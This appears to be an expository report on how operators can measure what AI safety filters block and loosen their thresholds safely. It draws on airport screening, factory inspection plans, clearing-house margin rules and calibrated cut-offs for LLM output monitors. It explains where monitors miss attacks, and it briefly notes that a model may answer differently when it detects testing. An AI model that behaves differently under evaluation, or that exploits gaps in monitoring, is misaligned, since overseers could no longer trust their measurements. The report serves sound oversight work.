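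The method gives no direct information about people whom every reviewer rejects, but it can narrow the range of possible misuse rates. In the example, the strict reviewer's data put the overall misuse rate between 0.1% and 10.1%, because 10% of the outcomes are missing. The lenient reviewer's data put it between 0.3% and 5.3%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* proves more generally that the most lenient decision-maker's data give the highest lower bound.

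An automatic filter with one cut-off does not allow such a comparison. Its operator may use different cut-offs in different countries or products, but the users differ too, so a difference in harm could come from the cut-offs or the users.

### Replaying and reviewing blocked requests

An operator can also send blocked requests to the model without the filter, in an isolated setting where no one receives the answers. If a request was for help with a cyberattack, staff can run the model's code against a copy of the target. Suppose a filter blocked 10,000 requests last month and the operator replays a random 400. The model refuses 300, gives useless answers to 80, and gives answers that would have helped an attacker to 20. That is 5%, so about 500 of the 10,000 blocks kept help from a user, with a 95% range of roughly 290 to 710.

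This method can overstate the harm prevented, because some users would have done nothing with the answer. It can also understate the harm, because a user who got a refusal might have reworded the request until the model answered. The model may also answer differently when there are signs that it is being tested. The isolation can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face break-in. And nobody should make a biological weapon to test whether the instructions work.

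Experts can read blocked requests without running anything. If they read 400 and judge 120 to be malicious, about 3,000 of the 10,000 blocked requests probably look malicious too, give or take 450. But reviewers are judging apparent intent, not whether a request would have led to harm. If between 1% and 30% of the malicious-looking requests would have led to harm, the filter prevented between 30 and 900 harmful events. Reading more requests would reduce the sampling error, but most of that range would remain.

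Reviewers who know that a filter blocked a request may assume that the block was justified. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber avoids this when evaluating the filters on its customer-facing AI agents. A stronger language model judges each sampled conversation without seeing the filter's decision. If the two disagree, an independent reviewer decides which was right before the case counts toward any published error rate. A sample of the cases where they agree goes through the same review, because both can make the same mistake.

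### Running other thresholds silently

Uber also tests each new version of a filter in "shadow mode". The new version scores sampled traffic without blocking anything, while the current version makes the real decisions. The same approach can show how many decisions a different threshold would change. Suppose that, out of a million requests, the live filter blocks 10,000, a looser setting would block 6,000, and a stricter one would block 15,000. The looser setting would release 4,000 of the blocked requests, and the stricter one would block 5,000 more.

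The comparison with the stricter setting is more informative because the 5,000 requests that only it would block went through, so the operator can check whether any of them led to a recorded incident. The live filter blocked the 4,000 requests that the looser setting would release, so they have no outcomes, and experts can only judge what they look like. Silent tests also can't follow a conversation past the point where the live filter interrupted it.

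Pal and colleagues warn against treating allow and block rates as error rates. A filter that blocks 1% of traffic might be stopping every attack or only harmless users, and two filters that each block 1% might never block the same request. To calculate an error rate, the operator needs to know which decisions were right, and the result depends on who defines "right". When Pal and colleagues tested their filter on messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, it blocked 92.2% of them. The filter's overall false-positive rate was 3.6% if those messages were counted as ones to block and 17.1% if they were counted as ones to allow.

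### Planting known threats

Airports also use the weapon images they insert into screeners' work to measure how many threats each screener finds. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put a threat into 2.9% of the images and told screeners immediately whether an item they suspected was one it had inserted.

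A screener's score partly reflects luck, since some images are much easier than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from differences in skill. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, if the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% on average. When 2.9% of bags have a planted image, a screener has to inspect around 3,400 bags to see 100. The airport data followed a standard formula for how reliability grows with test length, which gives 0.82 for 200 images and 0.90 for 400. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual screener.

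A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, because a screener who learns to spot bad editing may not be good at spotting bombs. In an earlier study, screeners thought that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Previous research had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

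An AI developer can estimate recall by planting known attacks in a filter's traffic or in the queue that human reviewers read. The estimate applies only to attacks like the planted ones, so it will be too high if real attacks are subtler. It also doesn't show how many real attackers there are. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represents what screeners actually need to find. Measuring false positives requires planting harmless cases too, because a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score on planted attacks alone.

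### Choosing which hidden cases to examine

Experts have time to review only some blocked cases, so an operator has to choose which ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) offers a way to choose when the concern is a model's worst errors. It measures conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, where loss is the squared error of a prediction. If a model gives a borrower a 10% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the loss is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81.

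Because the hidden cases may contain the largest errors, Mansouri calculates a range for the worst-case average instead of a single figure. The range depends on a sensitivity limit, Γ (gamma), which the analyst has to choose. It caps how much the odds of the outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases that have the same recorded characteristics. If p is the observed rate, the hidden rate must lie between

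p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

For an observed rate of 50% and a Γ of 2, the hidden rate is between 33% and 67%. For an observed rate of 1% and a Γ of 3, it is between 0.3% and 2.9%. In simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of the full range from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part of that width that came from hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

Accounting for cases with unobserved outcomes can change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models of loan default on 390,644 applications to the lender LendingClub. A model that gave extra weight to defaults did best when judged on the worst 5% of issued loans. The same model did worst when the estimate covered all applicants, even on the assumption that similar accepted and rejected applicants would have defaulted equally often. That result relies on extrapolation, because none of the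 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 had received a loan. The theory requires every type of case to have some chance of being observed, so a filter with a hard cut-off doesn't meet this requirement unless the operator adds a hold-out.

To decide which outcomes to recover, Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how much each would narrow the range per dollar. The best candidates have uncertain outcomes that would greatly change the loss. A prediction of 10% has a loss of either 0.01 or 0.81, while a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens. Reviewers who always start with the predictions closest to 50% may therefore learn little about the model's worst errors.

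Mansouri tested the ranking on issued loans with known repayments, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in ranked order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%, because a randomly chosen case accounts for an average share of the ambiguity. The comparison used a fixed model and a fixed cutoff for what counts as a large loss.

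A random sample is still needed alongside ranked selection, because the ranking is only as good as the model and the value of Γ behind it. In the loan experiment the true limit was 3, and when Mansouri assumed any tested value below 2, the estimated ranges never contained the right answer. A random sample of hidden cases can expose such a mistake because it includes cases that the model ranks low. It also gives a fair estimate of how common harm is, which a list of cases chosen for their large possible errors would not. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) relies on this property in a proof about labels that arrive late or not at all. If a share q of n labels arrive and a learner recovers B more at random, the main part of its error shrinks as if it had about nq + B labelled cases. The proof assumes that the learner can already estimate the missing labels well.

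The ranking is most useful when someone can recover the hidden outcomes. Mansouri could do this in the experiment on issued loans because LendingClub's data already contained the repayments, and a hospital may be able to trace patients who went elsewhere for treatment. A blocked request has no outcome to trace. An AI developer could use the ranking to choose which requests to show to experts or replay in isolation, but would get only a judgement of what would have happened.

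### Near misses as early warnings

Near misses happen much more often than accidents, so counting them can reveal a change in risk sooner. Suppose one filter misses 100 harmful requests a year and a second filter catches 95 of them. The other five might cause one or two harmful events, too few to show a trend. If the first filter is loosened and misses 200 a year, the second will catch about 190, and the operator can see the increase within a few months.

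The idea that small events predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In 1931 he estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion. Nobody can check the estimate, because Heinrich's original records are lost. Even a fixed ratio wouldn't prove that the small and large events had the same causes.

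Later evidence is mixed. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more of the less severe incidents were more likely to have a death later. But Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that large American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower death risk for passengers. This may be because careful airlines report more incidents.

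Counting minor incidents can give false reassurance about major accidents that have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, before a tower was overfilled with fuel in 2005 and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that the company had used injury rates to measure how well it was preventing fires and explosions.

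A near-miss count is therefore most useful when one more failed barrier could have turned the small events into the serious accident, and when equipment records them automatically, so the count doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. The two filters meet both conditions for ordinary attacks, but they would give no warning of an attack that gets past both, because the second filter would never catch it.

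## Rules for loosening a threshold without losing protection

Factory inspectors have followed written rules for relaxing their checks since the 1940s. These rules require some inspection to continue no matter how good the record is. European clearing houses have had rules about lowering their financial safeguards since the 2010s, which prevent a calm period from determining the threshold by itself. An AI developer can borrow from both, but also needs a way to decide whether a particular loosening is worth its risk.

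### Dodge's sampling plan

In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for checking products that come off a production line one at a time. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes its two steps.

1. Inspect every item until i good ones in a row have gone by.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the items. If one of them is defective, return to step 1.

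Inspectors replace each defective item they find with a good one. If a share p of the items is defective, the share that they inspect in the long run is

F(p) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The share of defective items that leaves the factory is p(1 − F(p)). The table shows the results for i = 100 and f = 5%.

| Defective when made | Share inspected | Defective when shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
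| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.005% |

Customers are worst off when the factory makes a middling number of defective items. If it makes many, inspectors spend nearly all their time on full inspection and catch them. Dodge called the worst value the average outgoing quality limit. If it occurs at a defect rate of p₁, the limit is

((i + 1)p₁ − 1) / i

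Here p₁ is about 2.48%, so the limit is 1.5%. A manager can promise customers this limit without knowing how many defective items the factory makes.

Like the step rule for thresholds, Dodge's plan relaxes a control after a good run and tightens it after a bad result. But under Dodge's plan inspectors keep checking 5% of the items, and only items they have checked count towards the good run. Each defective item has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, so on average 19 get past before inspectors find one, however common defects have become. If sampling stopped, there would be no such limit on the number that get past.

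The 1.5% limit assumes that defects occur at random and at a steady rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a limit even without this assumption, though a different one. Hryniewicz gives it as

(1/f − 1) / (i + 1/f)

For the same plan, this figure is 15.8%. It assumes a factory run by what a later statistician called an "evil demon", who knows which step the inspectors have reached. The demon makes 100 good items during full inspection, then only defective ones once inspectors start sampling 5% of items. On average, 19 defective items get through before the inspectors catch one, so 19 of every 120 items leave the factory defective. An attacker who can tell when a company has relaxed its checks could behave in much the same way, although critics call this behavior unrealistic for a factory. Sampling 20% of items instead of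 5% would cut the defective share to 3.8%.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Buyers who receive goods in batches often inspect a sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. ISO's standard for this work, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 1999), has three levels of inspection and rules for switching between them. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives the switching rules from a related American military standard.

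| Current level | What happens | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 batches in a row pass | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails | Normal |
| Normal | 2 of 5 consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | 5 batches in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 batches in a row without a return to normal | Sampling inspection stops |

The rule in the last row protects the buyer, who stops accepting goods based on a sample. The first row does not apply to the 1999 edition of the ISO standard, which changed the test for moving from normal to reduced inspection.

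A supplier needs ten good batches to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one bad batch. Ten good batches are weak evidence, since a supplier whose batches fail 20% of the time still has an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. Reducing inspection by mistake is tolerable because inspectors keep taking samples at the reduced level, and the next failure reverses the change. Under ISO's rules, a good record only makes a supplier eligible for reduced inspection, and the responsible authority decides whether to grant it.

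For an AI filter, the equivalent of sampling is to have experts review a random share of requests at every threshold, including the loosest. Their results will be less certain than a factory inspector's, because they have to judge what a user intends.

### Margins in calm markets

A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and guarantees that each will get what the other owes. It collects margin, a deposit that should cover its losses if a member defaults. Clearing houses usually calculate margin from past price movements, which leads to what regulators call procyclicality. Margin falls in calm periods and rises sharply when prices start to swing, just when members may be short of cash.

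The European Union's regulation on clearing houses, EMIR, limits how far calm markets can lower margins. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, states in its *Review of the RTS with respect to the procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023) that every clearing house must use at least one of three measures. The next table compares them with invented figures. A margin based on recent prices would be 100 in calm markets and 200 in a crisis, one based on past periods of stress would be 300, and one based on ten years of price data would be 140.

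| Measure | Calm margin | Crisis margin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Add a buffer of at least 25%, which the clearing house can use up in a crisis | 125 | 200 | 60% |
| Give stressed periods a weight of at least 25% | 150 | 225 | 50% |
| Never go below the margin implied by ten years of price data | 140 | 200 | 43% |

All three measures reduce the jump by making members pay more in calm periods. Their order of effectiveness depends on the figures and would change with a different crisis.

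The first severe test came in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Markets Media's *FIA Highlights CCP Margin Procyclicality Concerns to ESMA* reports that initial margin at nine major clearing houses rose 48% in three months, from $563.6 billion to $833.9 billion. Larger trading volumes can explain part of such a rise, but *Procyclicality in Central Counterparty Margin Models* (Odabasioglu, 2023) concludes that margin models around the world reacted severely even though clearing houses widely used tools to prevent this. The clearing houses held up well, and ESMA found that none in the EU had to start default procedures in March or April 2020.

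After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, energy prices and their volatility rose together, and margin calls strained commodity traders and other companies without easy access to cash. The increase sometimes exceeded the 25% buffer, so the buffer ran out early. ESMA's simulations showed that a larger buffer reduced shortfalls but raised the average margin, and the extra benefit shrank at very high levels. A buffer can also make matters worse if the clearing house doesn't release it in time. In the example above, the crisis margin would then be 250 instead of 200.

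ESMA kept the 25% minimum but proposed that each clearing house justify the size of its buffer and write down when it would use and rebuild it. It also proposed that clearing houses consider adding a floor, since 25% of a very low margin is a small buffer. The ECB (European Central Bank) had found in 2019 that a floor could be a simple and effective guard against excessively low margins. ESMA rejected fixed caps on how quickly margins can rise, because a cap could leave a clearing house with too little collateral. A company that limits how fast it loosens a filter should likewise avoid limiting how fast it can tighten it.

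More recent revisions have focused on making margin calls predictable. ESMA's *Final Report on the Draft RTS on Margin Transparency requirements* (2026) covers what clearing houses must explain about their models and the tools they must give members to simulate future calls. The Bank of England published near-final rules in November 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* that these rules leave its procyclicality policy unchanged, except to clarify how clearing houses may apply the buffer to some complex products.

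An AI developer could set a floor in the same way, by working out how strict a filter had to be during the worst weeks of the past few years, such as when a new jailbreak was spreading. The developer would then not loosen the filter beyond that setting, however many quiet months passed. Experience in 2020 and 2022 suggests that a floor based on past crises may still be too low for the next one.

### Comparing the benefit with the upper limit on harm

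A floor limits how far a threshold can move, but an operator still has to judge each change within that range. A cautious rule is to loosen a threshold only if the benefit exceeds the upper limit on the added harm.

Suppose a change would allow 50,000 requests a month that a filter now blocks. Reviewers first read a random 600 of these requests and find none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the requests could still be harmful, or 250 a month. If the allowed requests are worth an average of $2 each to users, the change is worth $100,000 a month. It passes the test if the average harmful request would cause less than $400 of damage.

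| Requests reviewed, none harmful | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful requests a month, at most | Average damage at which the change breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 250 | $400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | $2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 | $20,000 |

If a freed request brings an average benefit of b and a harmful one causes average damage of c, the number of clean reviews needed is

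n > 3c/b

The number of freed requests cancels out because it multiplies both the benefit and the harm. A service that frees a thousand requests a month needs as large an audit as one that frees a million, which puts small services at a disadvantage.

Under the formula, if a harmful request would cause an average of $10 million of damage, reviewers would have to read 15 million requests, or 25 years of the newly allowed traffic. That is impractical, so the operator needs a different kind of argument for severe and irreversible harms. For example, it might show that the newly allowed answers contain nothing that would help an attacker, or that a second, independent control would stop the harm. Without such an argument, the threshold should stay where it is.

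One harmful request in the sample doesn't automatically rule out the change. Finding one in 600 raises the upper limit to about 0.8%, or 395 a month, and the operator can repeat the comparison with that figure. The limit also rises if reviewers overlook harmful requests. If they miss 30% of them, as radiologists did with rare cancers, an audit of 600 that finds none could still mean up to about 357 harmful requests a month instead of 250.

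Using the upper limit puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen the control. An operator who used the most likely value instead would treat clean audits of 60 and 30,000 requests as equally reassuring. The upper-limit rule gives people who want a looser filter a reason to pay for a larger audit.

### Fixing the criteria before the results come in

Before anyone reads the first request, the operator should write down the size of the audit, the definition of a harmful request and the limit that would justify the change. Otherwise a team can repeat the audit until it gets the result it wants. If 0.5% of the newly allowed requests are harmful, an audit of 600 has about a 5% chance of finding none. A team that runs up to ten such audits and reports only a clean one has about a 40% chance of getting a clean result.

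The criteria should also specify which evidence counts. For rare or poorly recorded harms, a low number of incidents shouldn't count in favour of loosening, though a high number can count against it. The case for loosening then has to come from other sources, such as audits of blocked requests, new red-teaming or evidence that the underlying hazard has fallen. For frequent and well-recorded harms, such as incorrect refunds, the incident count can be part of the case.

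The operator should run every version of the filter on the same reference test, a fixed set of known attacks and harmless requests that nobody uses for training. The results should be compared with those of the original version as well as the previous one. Suppose the operator accepts any change that lowers recall by no more than half a percentage point. After ten such changes, recall could have fallen from 99% to 94%, and the filter would miss six times as many attacks. A fixed test becomes outdated as attackers change their methods, so the operator should also collect new attacks in a second set and test on both.

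Making one change at a time lets the operator tell which change caused a result. It also prevents a mistake like the one at Alaska Airlines, which loosened two controls that backed each other up.

Someone other than the team that wants to loosen a threshold can approve the change. The Bank of England's *Draft statement of policy* (2025) requires clearing houses to get permission for material changes to their models and parameters. The Bank's consultation paper *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* proposed a faster process for changes below the materiality threshold, so that supervisors could concentrate on the significant ones. An AI company could divide changes in the same way, but it should add up small changes before deciding whether they are material. Otherwise a team could avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones.

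### Staged release, reversal and expiry

An operator can limit the harm from a mistaken decision by loosening the threshold for a few users first. If the change applies to a random 1% of users, it lets through about 500 more requests a month instead of 50,000. If the audit was badly wrong and 5% of those requests are harmful, about 25 harmful requests would get through each month instead of 2,500. A trial this small reveals only large errors, and it has to last longer than reports of harm usually take to arrive. An attacker with many accounts may also find one with the looser filter.

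Reviewers should keep sampling after the threshold is loosened, with a rule that automatically restores the old setting if they find too much harm. If they read 5% of the newly allowed requests and recognise every harmful one, an average of 19 harmful requests will get past before they find the first, whatever the harm rate, as in Dodge's plan. With a 1% sample, the average is 99.

Reversing a change after reviewers find a single harmful request may be too sensitive. If the operator has decided to accept five harmful requests a month, a 5% sample will contain at least one of them in 22% of months, so the filter would almost certainly switch back within a year or so. Requiring two finds in the same month reduces the chance of an unnecessary reversal to about 28% a year. If the true number were 250 a month, reviewers would typically find a second one within a week, after about 38 others had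 got past the filter. Dodge and his colleague Mary Torrey adjusted his plan similarly in 1951, so that inspectors returned to full inspection only if a second defect followed soon after the first.

Automatic reversal works only if engineers have kept the old version ready to run. It can't undo harm that has already occurred, such as the release of dangerous instructions, so it shouldn't lower the standard of proof for loosening a threshold that guards against severe harms.

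A looser setting should also have an expiry date, after which the old one returns unless someone renews the change with new evidence. Financial regulators use similar time-limited permissions. A&O Shearman's *BoE consults on approach to use its requirements and permissions powers* (2026) describes a proposal to let new clearing houses operate temporarily without some of the usual rules. The Bank of England would meanwhile limit how much business they could do and would not waive its fundamental rules.

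Emergency restrictions need a review date too, or they may last for years after the reason for them has gone. A compulsory review on that date is safer than an automatic lapse. With an automatic lapse, the company could lose protection because somebody forgot the deadline.

### Statistical guarantees for a monitor's threshold

Statisticians have developed methods for choosing a cut-off with a guaranteed limit on errors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a monitor that scores the safety of a language model's output as the model writes it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the cut-off.

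To limit the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor misses, the operator collects n₀ outputs that are known to be unsafe and counts the number m that it misses at each cut-off. If ε is the highest acceptable miss rate, the operator picks the most permissive cut-off for which

(m + 1) / (n₀ + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 unsafe outputs and a limit of 5%, the monitor can miss up to four. With a limit of 1%, it can't miss any, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 unsafe outputs. This guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the operator might have collected, so a particular cut-off could do worse. A stricter version gives a chosen level of confidence in the individual cut-off. At 95% confidence and a limit of 1%, it requires about 300 unsafe outputs, even if the monitor misses none.

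The same approach can limit false alarms instead. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems and two collections of harmful exchanges, and the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limits. How much harm the monitor caught depended on the source of its scores. It caught nearly all the unsafe outputs in a collection scored by a specially trained classifier, but fewer than 80% in a set of red-team conversations scored by a general safeguard model, even though false alarms stayed within the limit in both. The researchers tested the limit on missed detections only on mathematical errors, where it also held, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

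Both guarantees assume that the examples used to choose the cut-off come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will later process. Selected data break this assumption. If an operator's only known unsafe cases are requests that its filter blocked and reviewers confirmed as harmful, the filter has missed none of them. The formula would then give a cut-off at least as loose as the current one, no matter what share of real attacks was getting through.

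Adding attacks from red-teaming helps, but the guarantee still covers only attacks like those in the collection. Suppose 90% of real attacks are familiar and the monitor misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are new and it misses 60% of those. An operator who calibrates on familiar attacks will expect a miss rate of 1%, when the true rate is 6.9%. Random audits of both blocked and allowed requests can bring the examples closer to real traffic, though the audits are unlikely to include many rare attacks. If attackers change their methods in response to the new cut-off, the examples will again no longer represent real attacks, so the operator has to recalibrate regularly.

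### Costs and objections

A floor can preserve restrictions that no longer serve a purpose, such as a block on questions about the old Log4Shell flaw. Reviewing the floor at fixed intervals reduces this problem, as long as reviewers can change the floor when evidence shows that the hazard is lower. The upper-limit rule also favours the existing setting, because a harmless change fails the test until someone has done enough work to show that it is harmless.

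Attackers also adapt to the rules. The upper limit from an audit of blocked requests covers only people who sent them before the change, not attackers who return or reword their requests once the filter is looser. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping the exact boundary secret and continuing to sample after the release.

An audit often costs little compared with a delay. Reading 30,000 requests at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If reviewers cost $50 an hour, the audit costs $50,000, or half of one month's benefit in the example. If a shortage of reviewers delays a harmless change by six months, users lose $600,000 in benefits. Experts in biology or cybersecurity cost more and are harder to find, so the comparison is less favourable for the most dangerous subjects.

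The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Reviewers who read 30,000 requests will see medical worries, legal problems and confidential code. Removing names doesn't help much if the text identifies the writer. A company can have a language model screen the sample first and show people only the doubtful cases, but the upper limit then depends on how many of the harmful requests the model detects. The company can also audit in stages and stop early if it finds enough harm to reject the change.

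An overly strict filter can injure people as well as inconvenience them. It may stop a patient from learning that a symptom is urgent, or a software engineer from fixing a flaw before an attacker finds it. Avoiding these losses is part of b, the benefit of a freed request. If one freed request in 1,000 led to a repair that prevented $10,000 of damage, the average benefit would rise from $2 to $12. At $20,000 of damage per harmful request, the audit would then need 5,000 clean reviews instead of 30,000. The incident record omits both the people an answer would have protected and the people the filter protects, so the operator has to look for both.
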